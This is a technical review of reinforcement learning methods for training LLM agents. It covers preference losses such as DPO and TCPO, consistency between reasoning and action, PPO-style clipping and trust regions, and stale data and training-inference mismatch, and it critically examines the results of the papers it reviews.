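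$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid s)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid s)}\right).$$

Training can minimise this loss without a separate network that predicts rewards. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and an update doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the difference between the logarithms becomes 2 ln 2 = 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

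The loss would also be 0.22 if the better reply became half as probable and the worse one an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in their log-probabilities. DPO can therefore make good replies less likely even as its loss falls.

### Pairs of steps

In TCPO, the items in a pair are single turns. The agent plays episodes of up to 50 steps, and the training program gives them a preference score of

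$$P = 50 \times \text{success} - \mathbf{1}[\text{invalid action}].$$

Successful episodes score above failed ones, and between two episodes with the same outcome, the one with more legal commands scores higher. A discount factor of 0.99 spreads the score over the steps of the episode. Two failed episodes can still form a pair if one contains fewer illegal commands, so the agent learns from failures even when it rarely succeeds.

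The derivation has a gap here. $Z(s)$ cancels only if both replies respond to the same situation. Jiao and colleagues first define a pair as two steps with the same history, but their loss and training procedure allow the two steps to have different histories. Suppose one agent is at the right countertop and another is in front of an empty drawer. The first is more likely to succeed whatever it writes next, and the loss would credit part of that advantage to its reasoning.

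### Weighting by the probability of the action

A reply's probability is that of its reasoning $z$ multiplied by that of its action $a$ given the reasoning. TCPO treats the second factor as a constant when it computes the gradient of the preference loss, so this part of the update acts directly on the reasoning alone. Jiao and colleagues then add action probability weighting (APW), which multiplies each reply's term in the loss by the probability of its action. With $p_i$ for that probability, the loss is

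$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -\ln \sigma(m_w - m_l), \qquad m_i = \beta\, p_i \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(z_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_i, a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

If one reasoning text leads to its command with a probability of 0.95 and another with a probability of 0.5, the first gets nearly twice the weight. This is a sensible way to assign credit, because a command that had only an even chance of following the reasoning reveals little about that reasoning. Likewise, the reasoning in the worse reply of a pair gets less of the blame if it was unlikely to lead to its command.

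Jiao and colleagues instead justify the weighting as an approximation to the exact formula that becomes accurate as $p$ approaches 1. Before training, the error is $p \ln p$, which is −0.02 when $p$ is 0.98 and −0.27 when $p$ is 0.67, the value corresponding to Zhai and colleagues' average in ALFWorld. The approximation is therefore less accurate in ALFWorld than in the card games. In the TCPO runs, most action probabilities were close to 1 with the weighting and more spread out without it.

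### The consistency penalty

Treating the action's probability as a constant does not keep it constant, because the model uses the same weights for its reasoning and its commands. APC adds a penalty for changes in that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TCPO}} = \tilde{\mathcal{L}} + \kappa\,\big\lVert \pi_\theta(a_w \mid s, z_w) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid s, z_w) \big\rVert_2 .$$

The coefficient κ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only to the better reply in each pair. The double bars denote the L2 norm, the usual measure of length. For a single probability, this is the absolute difference.

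If the reference model goes to the countertop with probability 0.98 after reasoning that recommends it, and the trained policy does so with probability 0.60, the difference is 0.38. With κ = 0.1, this adds 0.038 to the loss, which is small compared with the 0.69 that an undecided pair contributes. The table compares the penalty with the KL divergence, counting only two outcomes, the command in question and anything else.

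| Probability, reference → trained | Difference | Squared difference | KL, trained policy first | KL, reference model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 → 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.98 → 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.90 | 6.67 |
| 0.01 → 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |

In the last row, the command has become a hundred times rarer, but the penalty is only 0.0099. The KL divergence with the trained policy as the first argument is also small, because both models rarely choose the command. However, the difference between the two log-probabilities is 4.61.

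Small probabilities matter most for long actions. If an agent writes a program of 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.95 under the reference model, the whole program has a probability of 0.006. If training lowers each token's probability to 0.90, the program's probability falls to 0.00003. The penalty on the whole program is then 0.006, while the KL divergence, summed over the tokens, is about 2.1. Jiao and colleagues also describe APC as acting on the probabilities of action tokens. The norm for this program would be 0.5 if it were computed token by token, so APC would need the token version for coding agents. The choice matters less in ALFWorld, where commands are short.

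The penalty is also better at preventing damage than at repairing it. A model computes the command's probability $p$ from an internal score, and the slope of $p$ with respect to that score is $p(1-p)$. The plain difference therefore pulls the score back with a strength of 0.24 when $p$ is 0.60, but only 0.001 when $p$ has fallen to 0.001. For KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument, the corresponding strengths are 0.38 and 0.98.

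Jiao and colleagues preferred the L2 norm because, they say, it takes little compute, avoids the logarithm of zero and has linear gradients. The squared L2 norm does have linear gradients, but their formula uses the plain norm, which does not. They also tried KL divergence and report that it converged less well, but they give no figures. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, L2 distance was a much weaker predictor of forgetting than KL divergence, although APC has the narrower aim of preserving one step of the reply.

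### Results in ALFWorld

Jiao and colleagues used a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, which reads images as well as text. They trained it first on 45,000 examples written by GPT-4 and then online. PPO in the table is their rerun of Zhai and colleagues' system. The figures are success rates in per cent, and the average is weighted by how often each type of task occurred.

| Training | Pick | Pick two | Clean | Heat | Cool | Look | Average |
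|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.2 | 28.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 17.7 |
| PPO | 36.9 | 20.6 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| TCPO | 41.7 | 27.3 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 5.9 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

TCPO did better than PPO on every task type, and most of its advantage came from cleaning objects, heating them and examining them under a lamp. It also learned faster, reaching an average success rate of 20% after 620 steps, compared with 670 for plain DPO and 810 for PPO. All of these agents are weak compared with text-only ALFWorld agents trained with GRPO, which succeed in more than three quarters of episodes, so the results provide little evidence about whether a strong agent would benefit from TCPO.

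The strength of the penalty, κ, made a large difference. Average success was 13.3% with κ = 0.001, 20.8% with 0.01, 26.7% with 0.1 and 18.8% with 1. The decline at the highest value may be because a strong penalty could hold back useful changes.

Jiao and colleagues also tested the two components separately. The next table includes D3PO, an earlier preference method from which TCPO takes part of its derivation. GymCards is the set of four card and number games that Zhai and colleagues introduced.

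| Method | ALFWorld | GymCards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.0 | 32.8 |
| DPO | 18.8 | 31.5 |
| D3PO | 22.1 | 35.6 |
| Weighting only | 23.0 | 35.8 |
| APC only | 23.1 | 34.5 |
| Weighting, then APC | 24.5 | 37.6 |
| TCPO (both together) | 26.7 | 42.9 |

In ALFWorld, each component alone added about 4 points to plain DPO, and both together added 8. But D3PO did almost as well as either component alone, so the clearest benefit comes from the combination.

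### How firm the results are

The gain of 6.7 points over PPO may not be much larger than the noise. Each run lasted 2,000 to 3,000 sampling steps, and an episode can take 50, so a run might contain as few as 40 to 60 episodes. If each score pooled five runs of 60 episodes, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 3.4 points, half the reported gain. The tests may have been smaller than that. To the printed precision, TCPO's six success rates equal fractions with small denominators (5/12, 3/11, 1/4, 2/7, 1/17 and 1/3), which would be unlikely if each rate came from many episodes. Zhai and colleagues also reported a peak score of 21.7% for PPO, slightly higher than its score in the rerun.

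The κ experiment supports the same conclusion. With κ = 0.001, the penalty adds at most a few thousandths to the loss, so the agent should do about as well as one trained without APC. It scored 13.3%, but the versions without APC scored 18.8% (DPO) and 23.0% (weighting only), which is 5.5 and 9.7 points higher. Either the measurements are very noisy or the runs differed in some way that Jiao and colleagues do not mention.

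The description of these runs also conflicts with the results. According to the description, the κ experiment used the loss without the weighting. Yet the run with κ = 0.1 has exactly the same success rate as full TCPO on all six types of task, while the separate test of APC without weighting gave only 23.1%. The description is probably wrong, and the κ runs did include the weighting. Otherwise, the weighting contributed nothing.

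Jiao and colleagues report two different averages for PPO on the GymCards games, 42.7% in one table and 32.8% in another, and do not explain the discrepancy. TCPO averaged 42.9%, which is about the same as the first figure and about 10 points above the second. The table with the higher PPO average also gives scores for each game. TCPO beat PPO on EZPoints (50.0% against 35.0%), Points24 (11.1% against 7.0%) and, barely, Blackjack (40.3% against 39.3%), but did worse on NumberLine (70.0% against 89.4%). APC was unlikely to help on NumberLine, because the model's command was already almost certain after its reasoning.

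The experiments also measure success rather than the match between reasoning and action that APC should protect. Jiao and colleagues show an example of a mismatch, but they do not count how often mismatches occurred with and without the penalty. Their finding that action probabilities are close to 1 does not show that actions follow the reasoning, because an agent that goes to the fridge regardless of what it has written would also choose its command with a probability close to 1. Transplanting reasoning between situations, as Okcu and colleagues did, would distinguish that agent from one that follows its reasoning.

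APC can't detect a decline in the reasoning itself, such as the thought collapse that Wei and colleagues described. If the reasoning becomes an empty phrase and both models would choose the same command after it, the penalty is zero. Jiao and colleagues also present APC as a safeguard against forgetting, but they did not test general instruction following or any other ability outside the training tasks.

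### When the reference model maps reasoning to the wrong action

Protecting the original mapping from reasoning to action is only useful if that mapping is good. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a model with a poor one. They gave Gemma2 27B a choice of buttons with unknown average rewards and told it to use the upper confidence bound algorithm. The algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus an uncertainty bonus, which is higher for buttons the agent has rarely pressed. The model had to write out the calculation and then press the button with the highest score.

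The model's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. Even then, the model chose the best of the buttons it had already tried more often (58%) than the right one (21%). Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

APC would discourage an agent from closing that gap. Suppose the reference model follows correct reasoning with a probability of 0.21 and training raises this to 0.98. The penalty is 0.77κ, the same as if the probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.21. Limiting APC to the better reply in each pair does not help, because the penalty then holds down the probability of the recommended command. With κ = 0.1, the penalty is small enough that a consistent reward could overcome it, but the improvement would be slower. A penalty that applied only when the probability fell below its reference value would avoid this problem.

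Schmied and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Their main experiments give indirect support for this. They trained the smaller 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and both made better choices overall. The 2-billion-parameter model also tried 12% more of the available buttons after training.

Supervised training could correct the mapping before APC holds it constant. When Schmied and colleagues trained a model on examples from the algorithm, the model performed about as well as the algorithm. TCPO also begins with expert examples, so the mapping it preserves is presumably better than the pretrained model's. But the quality of those examples limits how well the agent can act on its reasoning.

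### Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

Another approach is to reward agreement between the model's reasoning and its answer, whether or not the two agreed before. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to watch videos of everyday activities and choose the next action from a list. After ordinary GRPO, reasoning and answer agreed in only 57.9% of cases. In one reply, the model reasoned that the ball should go onto the golf tee and then chose to hit it with a club.

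Chen and colleagues use a second model to estimate how probable the right answer is, given the first model's reasoning. Correct replies get a bonus if this probability is high compared with that of other replies to the same question. The second model is a slowly moving average of the first, so, unlike a frozen copy, its mapping from reasoning to answer can improve during training, but it can also slowly pick up damage. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 46.7% for GRPO. They also report a 24.5% improvement in consistency.

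Other methods use different judges:

- Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, studied models that mark the right object in an image after reasoning about a different one. They reward reasoning that makes the known correct answer more probable.
- *CORA* (2026) trains a small separate model to score whether the reasoning supports the answer and adds the score to the reward.
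- *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) returns the same reasoning to the model with the answer options in a new order. If the reasoning favours the red cup, the model should still choose the red cup when it moves from option B to option D.

Unlike APC, none of these methods depends on a good original mapping, but they need known answers, an extra model or a list of options to shuffle. They also address questions about images or video rather than long episodes. An agent in a kitchen, for example, usually has no known correct command at each turn. *Walk the Talk* (2026) does apply the idea to agents that act on images while they reason, rewarding them when their actions on the image match what they wrote.

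### Agreement across tool interfaces

A mapping from reasoning to action can also be too specific to the interface in which the agent learned it. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) give an extreme example in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. AgentLM-7B, a model trained on agent episodes, acts in WebShop through two commands, "search" and "click". When the researchers renamed them "find" and "press", the model's average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. APC would not prevent this, because it compares two models under the same interface, and both could rely on the familiar names.

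Tajdini and colleagues' method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), compares the same agent's tool choices under two interfaces. It first replaces every tool name with a neutral one, so that `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)` and the agent has to read the descriptions. It then makes a second version with new names, a different order and an inferior copy of each tool, such as one described as deprecated. The training program has a mapping between the tools in the two versions, so it can compare the agent's choices even though the agent has to write different text.

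One part of the penalty keeps the reasoning fixed, apart from the new names. With $x$ for the first prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the reply up to a decision, and $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ for the renamed versions, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Like APC, this part compares the probabilities of actions given the reasoning. But both distributions come from the current policy, and training treats the second as fixed, so the mapping from reasoning to action can change as long as it does not depend on the names. The other part lets the agent reason afresh under each interface, including the one with inferior copies, and compares its average choices. The reference distribution gives these copies zero probability, which the software replaces with a tiny number to keep the divergence finite. Even occasional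 use of an inferior copy therefore incurs a large penalty. If the tiny number is $10^{-12}$ and the agent chooses an inferior copy with probability 0.1 and otherwise chooses the right tool, the divergence is 2.44.

Tajdini and colleagues tested two Qwen models on single-turn tool calls. The changed interfaces in the table did not appear in training. They contained typos, misleading extra tools, or cheaper and faster alternatives to the familiar tool. The figures are accuracy percentages.

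| Training | 3B, original interface | 3B, changed interfaces | 4B, original interface | 4B, changed interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| GRPO, neutral names in the test only | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| GRPO on varied interfaces | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same with the consistency penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Under changed interfaces, the consistency penalty itself added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. Most of the total improvement came from neutral names and varied training data. Each setting had one training run, so the penalty's gains could partly be chance, although it helped both models in all three groups of changes.

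The WebShop agent benefited more clearly. Tajdini and colleagues trained it to match its own earlier behaviour under neutral action names and to make the same choices after the actions were renamed. With the actions named "find" and "press", its reward rose from 5.5 to 76.0. When they gave each of the two actions the other's original name, the reward was zero before and after training. The complete method avoids such cases by translating every action name into a neutral one before the agent sees it.

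### Agreement between sub-tasks and the whole task

A third kind of consistency concerns agents that learn parts of a task separately. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pursue a drone. The two sub-tasks are choosing a heading and adjusting speed to keep the right distance. The agent issues commands without writing reasoning first, because it has to decide several times a second.

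If the two sub-tasks are independent, the probability of a combined command should be the product of the probabilities of its two parts. Suppose the agent turns left with probability 0.8 when it sees only the information relevant to steering, and speeds up with probability 0.7 when it sees only the information relevant to speed. When it sees all the information, it should do both with probability 0.56. If it instead gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, the divergence from the product is 0.28. Zhao and colleagues add this divergence to the loss, computed over only the most probable combinations.

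They also rescale the rewards of the available actions, because the unscaled rewards differ too little to learn from. The table shows the effect of each change on the combined task. Disagreement is their measure of the gap between the combined policy and the product.

| Rescaled rewards | Consistency penalty | Success, % | Precise success, % | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.54 | 0.02 | 1.163 |
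| No | Yes | 6.71 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| Yes | No | 78.96 | 57.67 | 7.174 |
| Yes | Yes | 82.54 | 62.75 | 0.008 |

The penalty almost eliminated disagreement but raised success by only 3.6 points, while rescaling the rewards raised success by more than 70 points. The agent in the second row was highly consistent but still failed in 93% of cases, so agreement alone can be a poor indicator of success.

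The product is also the wrong target when the sub-tasks interact. If the drone should slow down before a sharp turn but not when flying straight, the best speed depends on the heading, and no product of two separate policies can represent that dependence. The penalty would then pull the agent away from the better policy, just as APC does when the reference model's mapping is wrong.

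## Limiting the size of each update

Even with a penalty on distance from the original model, a single update can go badly wrong. Training can guard against this by limiting how far the policy moves from the one that produced the latest data. Training programs usually split a batch of episodes into several mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the last mini-batch, the model has moved away from the policy that produced the batch, so the data describe the results of choices it might no longer make, and they become less reliable as a guide the further it moves.

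Even if each update is small, many updates can move a policy far from the original model. Suppose each batch can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of 1.2. An action that starts with a probability of 0.001 can then reach 0.49 after 34 batches. If all other actions are grouped together, each batch changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.014, but the final divergence from the starting policy is 2.71.

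### The probability ratio and clipping

PPO and GRPO judge each token by its probability ratio. With $\mu$ for the policy that sampled the data and $\pi$ for the current one, the ratio for token $w_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{\pi(w_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(w_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The training objective for each token is

$$\min\big(r_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

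where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If the advantage $A$ is positive and the ratio passes 1.2, a further rise no longer improves the objective, so the token drops out of the gradient. The same happens if the advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 0.8.

When clipping applies to a token, it removes that token's own contribution to the gradient but does not reverse the change in its probability. Updates to other tokens can still move that probability further because they change the same weights, so clipping does not impose a hard limit. At the first mini-batch of a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until the model has been updated.

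### Two changes that clipping misjudges

The ratio measures the relative change in a token's probability, which can differ greatly from the absolute change. The table compares two tokens under ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The KL divergence takes the sampling policy as its first argument and groups all other tokens into a single outcome.

| Probability | Advantage | Ratio | Effect of clipping | Probability moved | KL divergence |
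|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.003 | Positive | 3.00 | Stops the token's update | 0.002 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | Negative | 0.81 | None | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Clipping stops the first change and allows the second, which moves 95 times as much probability.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how PPO estimates total variation, the quantity it tries to limit. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens, which equals half the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over tokens sampled from $\mu$. PPO's test uses a single sampled token in place of that average. The rare token in the table has $|r_t - 1| = 2$, but the old policy samples it only once in a thousand times, so it contributes only 0.001 to the total variation.

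Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), appeared in February 2026. It drops a token from the gradient if the ratio is moving away from 1 in the direction of the advantage and the divergence between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Storing both full distributions at every position would take too much memory, so DPPO estimates the divergence in one of two ways:

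- The binary estimate considers only the sampled token and everything else. For total variation, this gives $|\mu(w_t \mid s_t) - \pi(w_t \mid s_t)|$.
- The top-K estimate tracks the 20 most probable tokens, adds the sampled one if necessary, and groups the rest together.

Both the binary and top-K estimates can underestimate the divergence. For example, if the sampled token's probability stays at 0.1 while two other tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 swap values, the total variation is 0.3. The top-K estimate would be 0.3, but the binary estimate would be 0. In practice, the two estimates performed about equally well.

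The threshold matters as much as the estimate. Most of the larger total-variation experiments used $\delta = 0.2$, which would still allow the drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, would block it.

### What DPPO improved

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO approached 100%, but two methods with no limit on update size eventually collapsed, even at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶.

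They then searched for the smallest restriction that would prevent an otherwise unlimited run from collapsing. Blocking updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates met the 0.5 condition. This is good evidence that a few large penalties cause the collapse, but not that DPPO blocks them better than PPO does. When a token's probability has fallen by at least 0.5, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping would stop these updates too.

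DPPO's clearer advantage is that it lets the probabilities of rare tokens change. Removing the ratio limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made GRPO learn considerably faster. The tokens clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which can change the direction of a solution.

In five larger experiments on mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO. GRPO collapsed in one of the five, and CISPO, a method that never stops a token's update, collapsed in another. There is much less evidence for agents. The only multi-turn test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model in an easy Sudoku environment. It was one of several small comparisons, most of which favoured DPPO.

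### Long episodes and stale data

Agents make any limit per token harder to rely on. Qi and colleagues prove that the expected reward $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ \ge\ L - 4\xi\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the improvement that the old data predict, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)$ is the total variation at token $t$. As *Stale but Stable* (2026) stresses, the penalty is a sum over tokens rather than an average. With a maximum reward of 1 and a total variation of 0.001 per token, it is 0.4 for a reply of 100 tokens and 24 for an episode of 6,000. A success rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the second guarantee is empty.

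Token ratios also multiply over a text. If 50 tokens each have a ratio of 1.02, which is well within the limits, the whole text becomes 2.7 times as probable. *EPIC* (2026) therefore clips based on the combined ratio of all the text up to each token, and reports better reasoning performance than other clipping methods. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO does not address this accumulation, because it applies the same threshold to each token separately.

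Episodes also vary in length, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how waiting for the slowest one leaves computers idle. This encourages developers to generate new episodes while the model is still training, so the data come from older versions of the policy. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), an episode ages both while the agent is generating it and while it waits in a queue for training. Allowing older episodes into training slowed early learning in the paper's experiments.

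Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, measured how much training on older data harms agents' performance. They collected more data before each round of updates, so later updates used older data. Quadrupling the amount of data for ALFWorld lowered success from 60.8% to 52.7%. In mathematics with a Python tool, an eightfold increase lowered single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 competition from 27.0% to 19.5%.

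A cap on age alone does not determine how far the policy has moved, because the distance also depends on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that age and learning rate jointly determine whether a run is stable. Lowering the learning rate can stabilise a run, but it can also only delay the collapse, so a short trial may look stable even if the full run would collapse.

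Limits on whole sequences can help in long runs. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compares training with and without such a limit at seven stages between about 5,100 and 5,900 updates. The average score on two mathematics competitions was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher with the limit, although neither run collapsed during that period.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

The ratio also contains error because one program, built for speed, generates the agent's text and another computes the updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities because they round differently and perform calculations in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases in which the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens, and concludes that the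 mismatch alone can cause collapse.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train, new}}}{\pi_{\text{sample, old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train, new}}}{\pi_{\text{train, old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train, old}}}{\pi_{\text{sample, old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}.$$

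Suppose the sampling program gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.013. The mismatch ratio is 1.3, so the combined ratio exceeds 1.2 before any update. The update ratio is exactly 1, so it does not reflect the discrepancy. DPPO's total-variation test measures a difference of only 0.003.

Many training systems clip on the update ratio, using old probabilities recomputed by the training program. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, training collapsed with this method, and an otherwise stable DPPO run also collapsed when it was switched to recomputed probabilities. Measuring updates from the sampling program's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, saving about a quarter of the training compute.

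Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in agents that use tools to solve mathematics questions. They ran GRPO four times on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 1,024 attempts per batch, and every run collapsed. Some runs made only one update per batch, so stale data could not explain their failure, and the usual remedies did not help. They therefore suspected the mismatch, although the four failures alone cannot confirm it. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 has since adopted one of their remedies, which excludes whole attempts according to their average ratio.

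Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch grows during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the numerical part as roughly constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that its size depends on the current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. If so, limiting updates also reduces an error that makes the limits unreliable. Another source of mismatch is easier to remove. Converting generated tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, and passing the original token IDs to the training program prevents this.

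Mismatch may not be the only cause of collapse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) argues that mismatch does not explain why search agents often collapse under GRPO while PPO remains comparatively stable.

### ARLArena's comparison and SAMPO

Wang and colleagues compared several update rules on the same agent tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the household, shopping and box-pushing environments. They first stabilised training by other means. In ALFWorld, the household environment, supervised training on the model's own high-scoring episodes raised GRPO's success rate by 20.7 points, a format penalty added 7.3, and a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model added 18.1.

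They then varied how training treats large ratios. GRPO clips each token. CISPO caps a token's weight but keeps updating it, and SAPO reduces the weight gradually. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole reply of $T$ tokens, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\bar r = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln r_t\Big).$$

It then clips all the tokens together. In this comparison, a "reply" is a single turn, because the training program splits each episode into turns. The table gives success rates in per cent.

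| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 |
| SAPO | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 |
| CISPO | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| GiGPO | 81.1 | 56.6 | 82.7 |
| GiGPO with task filtering | 60.6 | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| SAMPO | 92.7 | 77.7 | 88.9 |

In ALFWorld, SAPO and CISPO improved quickly, then collapsed around step 130. The gradient and the KL divergences from the sampling policy and the reference model rose sharply, while the share of correctly formatted actions and the success rate fell together.

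During SAPO's collapse, most of the out-of-range tokens came from failed attempts whose probability had already dropped. PPO would have stopped penalising these tokens, but SAPO continued to penalise them. Excluding failed replies with a low average ratio raised SAPO's success rate from 25.2% to 76.9% and CISPO's from 54.4% to 78.9%. This improvement is much stronger evidence than the measurements alone that the continued penalties caused the collapse, and it is consistent with the cause that Qi and colleagues isolated in mathematics. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, raising SAPO's success rate to 48.1% but lowering CISPO's to 38.5%.

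GSPO's limits need careful tuning. Averaging over a reply keeps the ratio close to 1, so the limits have to be much narrower than 0.8 and 1.2. In ALFWorld, tightening the limits once raised success by 3.4 points, but tightening them again lowered it by 9.9.

Stable Agentic Multi-turn Policy Optimization (SAMPO) combines GSPO's clipping, GiGPO's comparison of actions taken in the same state, and a filter that replaces tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It averages 86.4% success over the three environments, compared with 68.0% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues report a 25.2% improvement, but that figure averages success rates with task scores on very different scales.

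It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clipping. On WebShop and Sokoban, GiGPO with filtering, which lacks this clipping, comes within 3 points of SAMPO. In ALFWorld, SAMPO leads GiGPO with filtering by 32 points, so clipping seems to matter most there. The GRPO baseline is also modest, since another team's GRPO agent reached 75.8% in ALFWorld with a model less than half the size.

With plain GRPO, filtering lowered ALFWorld success to 49.6%. It removed the tasks on which every attempt failed, where a small format penalty has the strongest effect.

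### One ratio per turn

PPO clips the update for each token separately, but an agent acts in turns, choosing a search query or a command in each one. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) examines a failed PPO run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answers questions using a search engine. Before the collapse, most of the clipped tokens were angle brackets and other formatting symbols. After about step 250, the agent increasingly broke its output format, its searches stopped working and the gradient exploded.

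The SORL framework gives every token in a turn the same ratio, which is the geometric mean of the tokens' individual ratios. For a turn of four tokens with ratios of 3, 1, 0.5 and 1, the shared ratio is 1.11. Using a shared ratio substantially reduced the size of the gradient, but performance still sometimes dropped sharply.

SORL therefore adds clipping-triggered normalisation. It computes the part of the update that clipping has removed, $C$, and divides the remaining gradient by the larger of its length and 1:

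$$g_{\text{SORL}} = \frac{g}{\max(\|C\|,\, 1)}.$$

If the clipped part has a length of 4, the update is a quarter of its original size. A heavily clipped batch probably fits the current policy badly, so a smaller step is sensible.

The main experiments allowed up to three turns per question and made two updates per batch of 512 episodes. On two question-answering datasets, ordinary PPO's average performance over three runs peaked and then collapsed, while the PPO version of SORL maintained its performance. It also remained stable with four updates per batch, where the later updates use staler data.

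Li and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 45.4% with ordinary PPO, 53.9% with SORL's version of PPO and 55.3% with its version of GRPO. The PPO baseline was weak, since the untrained model scored 48.0% when it reasoned step by step without searching. SORL's GRPO version keeps a separate ratio for each token and adds only the normalisation, so the turn-level ratio was not necessary for the best result.

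The turn-level limits are very loose. SORL clips at 0.8 and 1.2, but a 100-token turn has to become about 83 million times as probable before the geometric mean of its token probability ratios reaches 1.2. Li and colleagues present a lower rate of clipping as a sign of stability, but it is partly a result of the averaging.

GSPO collapsed in their search experiments, although it was among the more stable methods in ARLArena. Sequence length may explain the difference. ARLArena averages over one turn, while averaging over a whole search episode can hide a large change in one query. The tasks, models and clipping limits also differ, so only a direct comparison could show whether sequence length is responsible.

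### Extreme ratios after tool calls

Averages over a batch can hide the tokens that destabilise training. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) separates the text an agent writes before a tool call from the text it writes afterwards. For each part, it tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio, the value that only 5% of tokens exceed. This value grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts, while average reward, loss, entropy and overall KL divergence remained stable.

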